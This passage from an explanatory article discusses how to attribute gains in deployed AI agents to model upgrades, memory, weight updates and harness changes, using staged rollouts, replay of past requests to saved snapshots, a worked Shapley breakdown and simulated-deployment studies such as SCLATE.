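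A change to the harness can have effects of about the same size. Heule, Jia and Jain, in *Improving agent with semantic search*, gave two groups of Cursor users the same model, but only one group's agent could search the code by meaning. That group kept 0.3% more of the agent's code overall and 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without the tool, requests from dissatisfied users rose by 2.2%. If Cursor had released the search tool and a new checkpoint on the same day, it could not have told from its usage figures which one had helped.

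### Introducing a change in stages

A company may not want to keep a useful memory from half of its employees for months. It can instead give the memory to one team after another, in random order, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. The estimated effect is

(change in the team with memory) − (change in the team still waiting)

Suppose the sales team's score rises from 60% to 70% after it gets the memory, while the finance team's rises from 58% to 63% without it. The estimated gain from the memory is 10 − 5 = 5 points. This assumes that the two scores would otherwise have risen equally, which is doubtful if the host upgrades the model and the new version mainly improves answers to sales questions. Teams that already have the memory are also poor comparisons for teams that get it later, because the earlier teams' notes may still be improving. With only two teams, nobody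 can tell the effect from chance, however many questions each team asks.

A gradual release isn't a staggered trial if users choose when to join. In January 2026, GitHub opened Copilot's memory to users on all paid plans who turned it on (GitHub, 2026). In March, it extended the memory to every individual subscriber who didn't opt out, while organizations kept control over their own members (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). The January volunteers were probably keener than other users, and after March the main group without the memory was companies that had declined it. In either period, comparing users with and without the memory would mix its effect with differences between the users.

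Results also depend on when they are measured, because Copilot deletes memories after 28 days, although an agent can keep a useful one by saving it again. One week into a trial, the memory store is still filling up. After six months, it holds mostly recent memories and those that agents chose to renew.

### Replaying old requests to saved snapshots

If a company has kept complete records, it can give past requests to old and new versions of the agent. This is the closest it can come to resetting a live agent, and it doesn't expose anyone to worse answers.

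Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used replay to separate the effect of better prompts from the effect of a better model. They asked people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts, and randomly assigned them to different image generators. The analysis covered 1,893 participants. People with the newer DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people with DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran both groups' prompts through both models. The table shows improvements over DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts, on a scale where identical images score 1.

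| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model produced 51% of the total improvement, and Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to better prompts. But this split depends on which change comes first, as it does with notes and trained weights. The better prompts improved the old model's results by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. If the prompts had changed first, about 12% of the improvement would have been attributed to them instead of nearly half.

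To replay an agent's past requests, the company has to restore the database as it was on the day of each request, or an answer that was correct then will look wrong. It also needs access to the old model, so it should run the baseline before the host retires that model. Replay works best for requests that need only one reply. In a longer conversation, the employee's second message depends on the agent's first answer, which may change with a new version. The company then has to simulate the employee or score only the first answer.

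GitHub also used old tasks to test Copilot's memory. Agents first worked on earlier tasks and saved what they found, then reviewed a later set of code changes. Memory raised precision (the share of the agents' comments that were right) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems they found) by 4%. The engineers made the test harder by including an unusually large number of memories from abandoned work. They don't say how many code changes they used or how much the results varied.

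### Splitting a 12-point rise

Suppose the sales-database agent answered 60% of questions correctly in January and 72% in June. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In between, the host upgraded the model, the agent accumulated notes, and the company trained an adapter for the new model. The harness stayed the same. The company replays 2,000 questions from each month to its saved snapshots and has the same people check all the answers.

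| Version of the agent | January questions | June questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 60% | 64% |
| New model alone | not run | 67% |
| New model with notes | not run | 71% |
| New model with adapter | not run | 70% |
| New model with notes and adapter | not run | 72% |

The old agent does 4 points better on June's questions, so those 4 points come from the questions. The upgrade adds 3 more. The notes and the adapter together add the remaining 5. The notes are worth 4 or 2 of those points, depending on whether they come first or second, and the adapter 3 or 1, so their Shapley values are 3 and 2:

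12 = 4 (task mix) + 3 (model upgrade) + 3 (memory) + 2 (weight updates)

The company can check the first figure without a replay. In January, half of the questions were simple lookups and half needed several steps. The old agent got 80% of the simple ones and 40% of the others right. In June, 60% were simple. If its accuracy on each type stayed the same, the old agent would get 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64% of June's questions right, which matches the replay. If it had scored 66% instead, the extra 2 points might have come from employees wording their requests more clearly. The share of simple questions may have risen because people with difficult ones stopped using the agent, which the company can check in its records of abandoned requests.

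The 3 points for the upgrade also depend on the order. If the old model would have scored 70% with the same notes, the upgrade added only 1 point for an agent that already had them. Each score also has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so the 1 point that the adapter adds to the notes could be chance. Comparing the versions question by question would narrow the margin somewhat, but all the results would still come from one agent with one history.

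A live trial can test part of this breakdown. If the company hides the notes from the agent for a random tenth of June's questions, accuracy on those questions should fall only from 72% to about 70%, because the adapter is still there. A much larger fall would suggest that the replay had missed something, such as a benefit of the notes in long conversations.

### Imitating deployment in the laboratory

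*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an agent with frozen weights could improve using only the feedback that an ordinary deployment produces. The agent worked in a simulated bank, where it had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a customer's account. A second model played the customer. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds.

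One version of the agent kept no memory. Another was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and wrote a rule to its memory. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In a separate experiment, each of the two models read the finished memory that the other had built with corrections. The table gives average success over the four rounds.

| | No memory | Success or failure only | With corrections | Other model's memory |
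|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Since only the memory carried over, the gains between rounds almost certainly came through context. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The versions without memory stayed about level.

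It is less clear that the agents learned anything general. By the later tasks of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, but the agents with corrections solved only slightly more tasks in that round than those without memory (9 against 6, and 26 against 22). Tablan and colleagues regard this as no real difference and suggest that the tasks had little in common. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came when agents repeated a task after receiving its solution.

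Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because its entries are instructions for particular situations, the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and another model can use the entries too. The last point does not rule out stored answers, since a sheet of correct answers would also help another model with the same tasks. A simple store of the verified actions would be a useful control, and so would new versions of each task. The results come from one run per condition, with feedback that was always right, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Remembering solutions would still be valuable to a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems.

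*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Apple, imitates a longer deployment by running ordinary agents on a simulated clock that moves normally while an agent works and skips the idle hours between tasks. Nightly memory maintenance and the start and end of each session still happen in the right order. A test covering 30 workdays over 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours. The system can also save and restore the agent and its memory, which a company can seldom do with a live product.

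One study compared ten models on the workday tasks from *MetaClaw*, testing each in ten combinations of harness and memory. Every memory system improved on the same harness without memory, but the size of the gain varied greatly. Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8 points from Claude Code's built-in memory and 16.2 from that of Hermes, another agent harness. An added memory product did worse than the built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. Each combination had only one run, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

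The agents without memory could still search the transcripts of earlier sessions, so they weren't completely stateless. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this far more than the other models and had the highest scores without memory, 63.9% in Claude Code and 73.4% in Hermes. Its gain from memory therefore understates how much it used earlier sessions. A company that switches off its agent's notes but leaves old conversations searchable would underestimate this use in the same way.

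Jung and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the first 20 workdays and tested it on the last ten. It learned by imitating a larger model that could see corrections to its work. Test accuracy rose in all six combinations of harness and memory, by 7.6 to 11.8 points in five of them, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. In Claude Code, accuracy rose from 9.2% to 16.8% without a memory and from 10.1% to 21.8% with the memory product Mem0. This is good evidence that training on a job can help with later work. But the model went through the first 20 days five times before the test, whereas a deployed agent would see each day only once and have to do that day's work before learning from it.

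Training also changed what the model wrote down. With a memory system called Hindsight in Hermes, the share of saved facts that mentioned one of the benchmark's procedural rules rose from 23.6% to 40.6%. In live use, a weight update could therefore improve the agent's answers weeks later through better notes, and an evaluator might credit the memory alone. Swapping notes between the old and new weights would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the notes. *SCLATE* makes such swaps practical, but its simulated users neither learn to ask better questions nor give up on the agent, so a company would still need a randomized trial to measure those effects.
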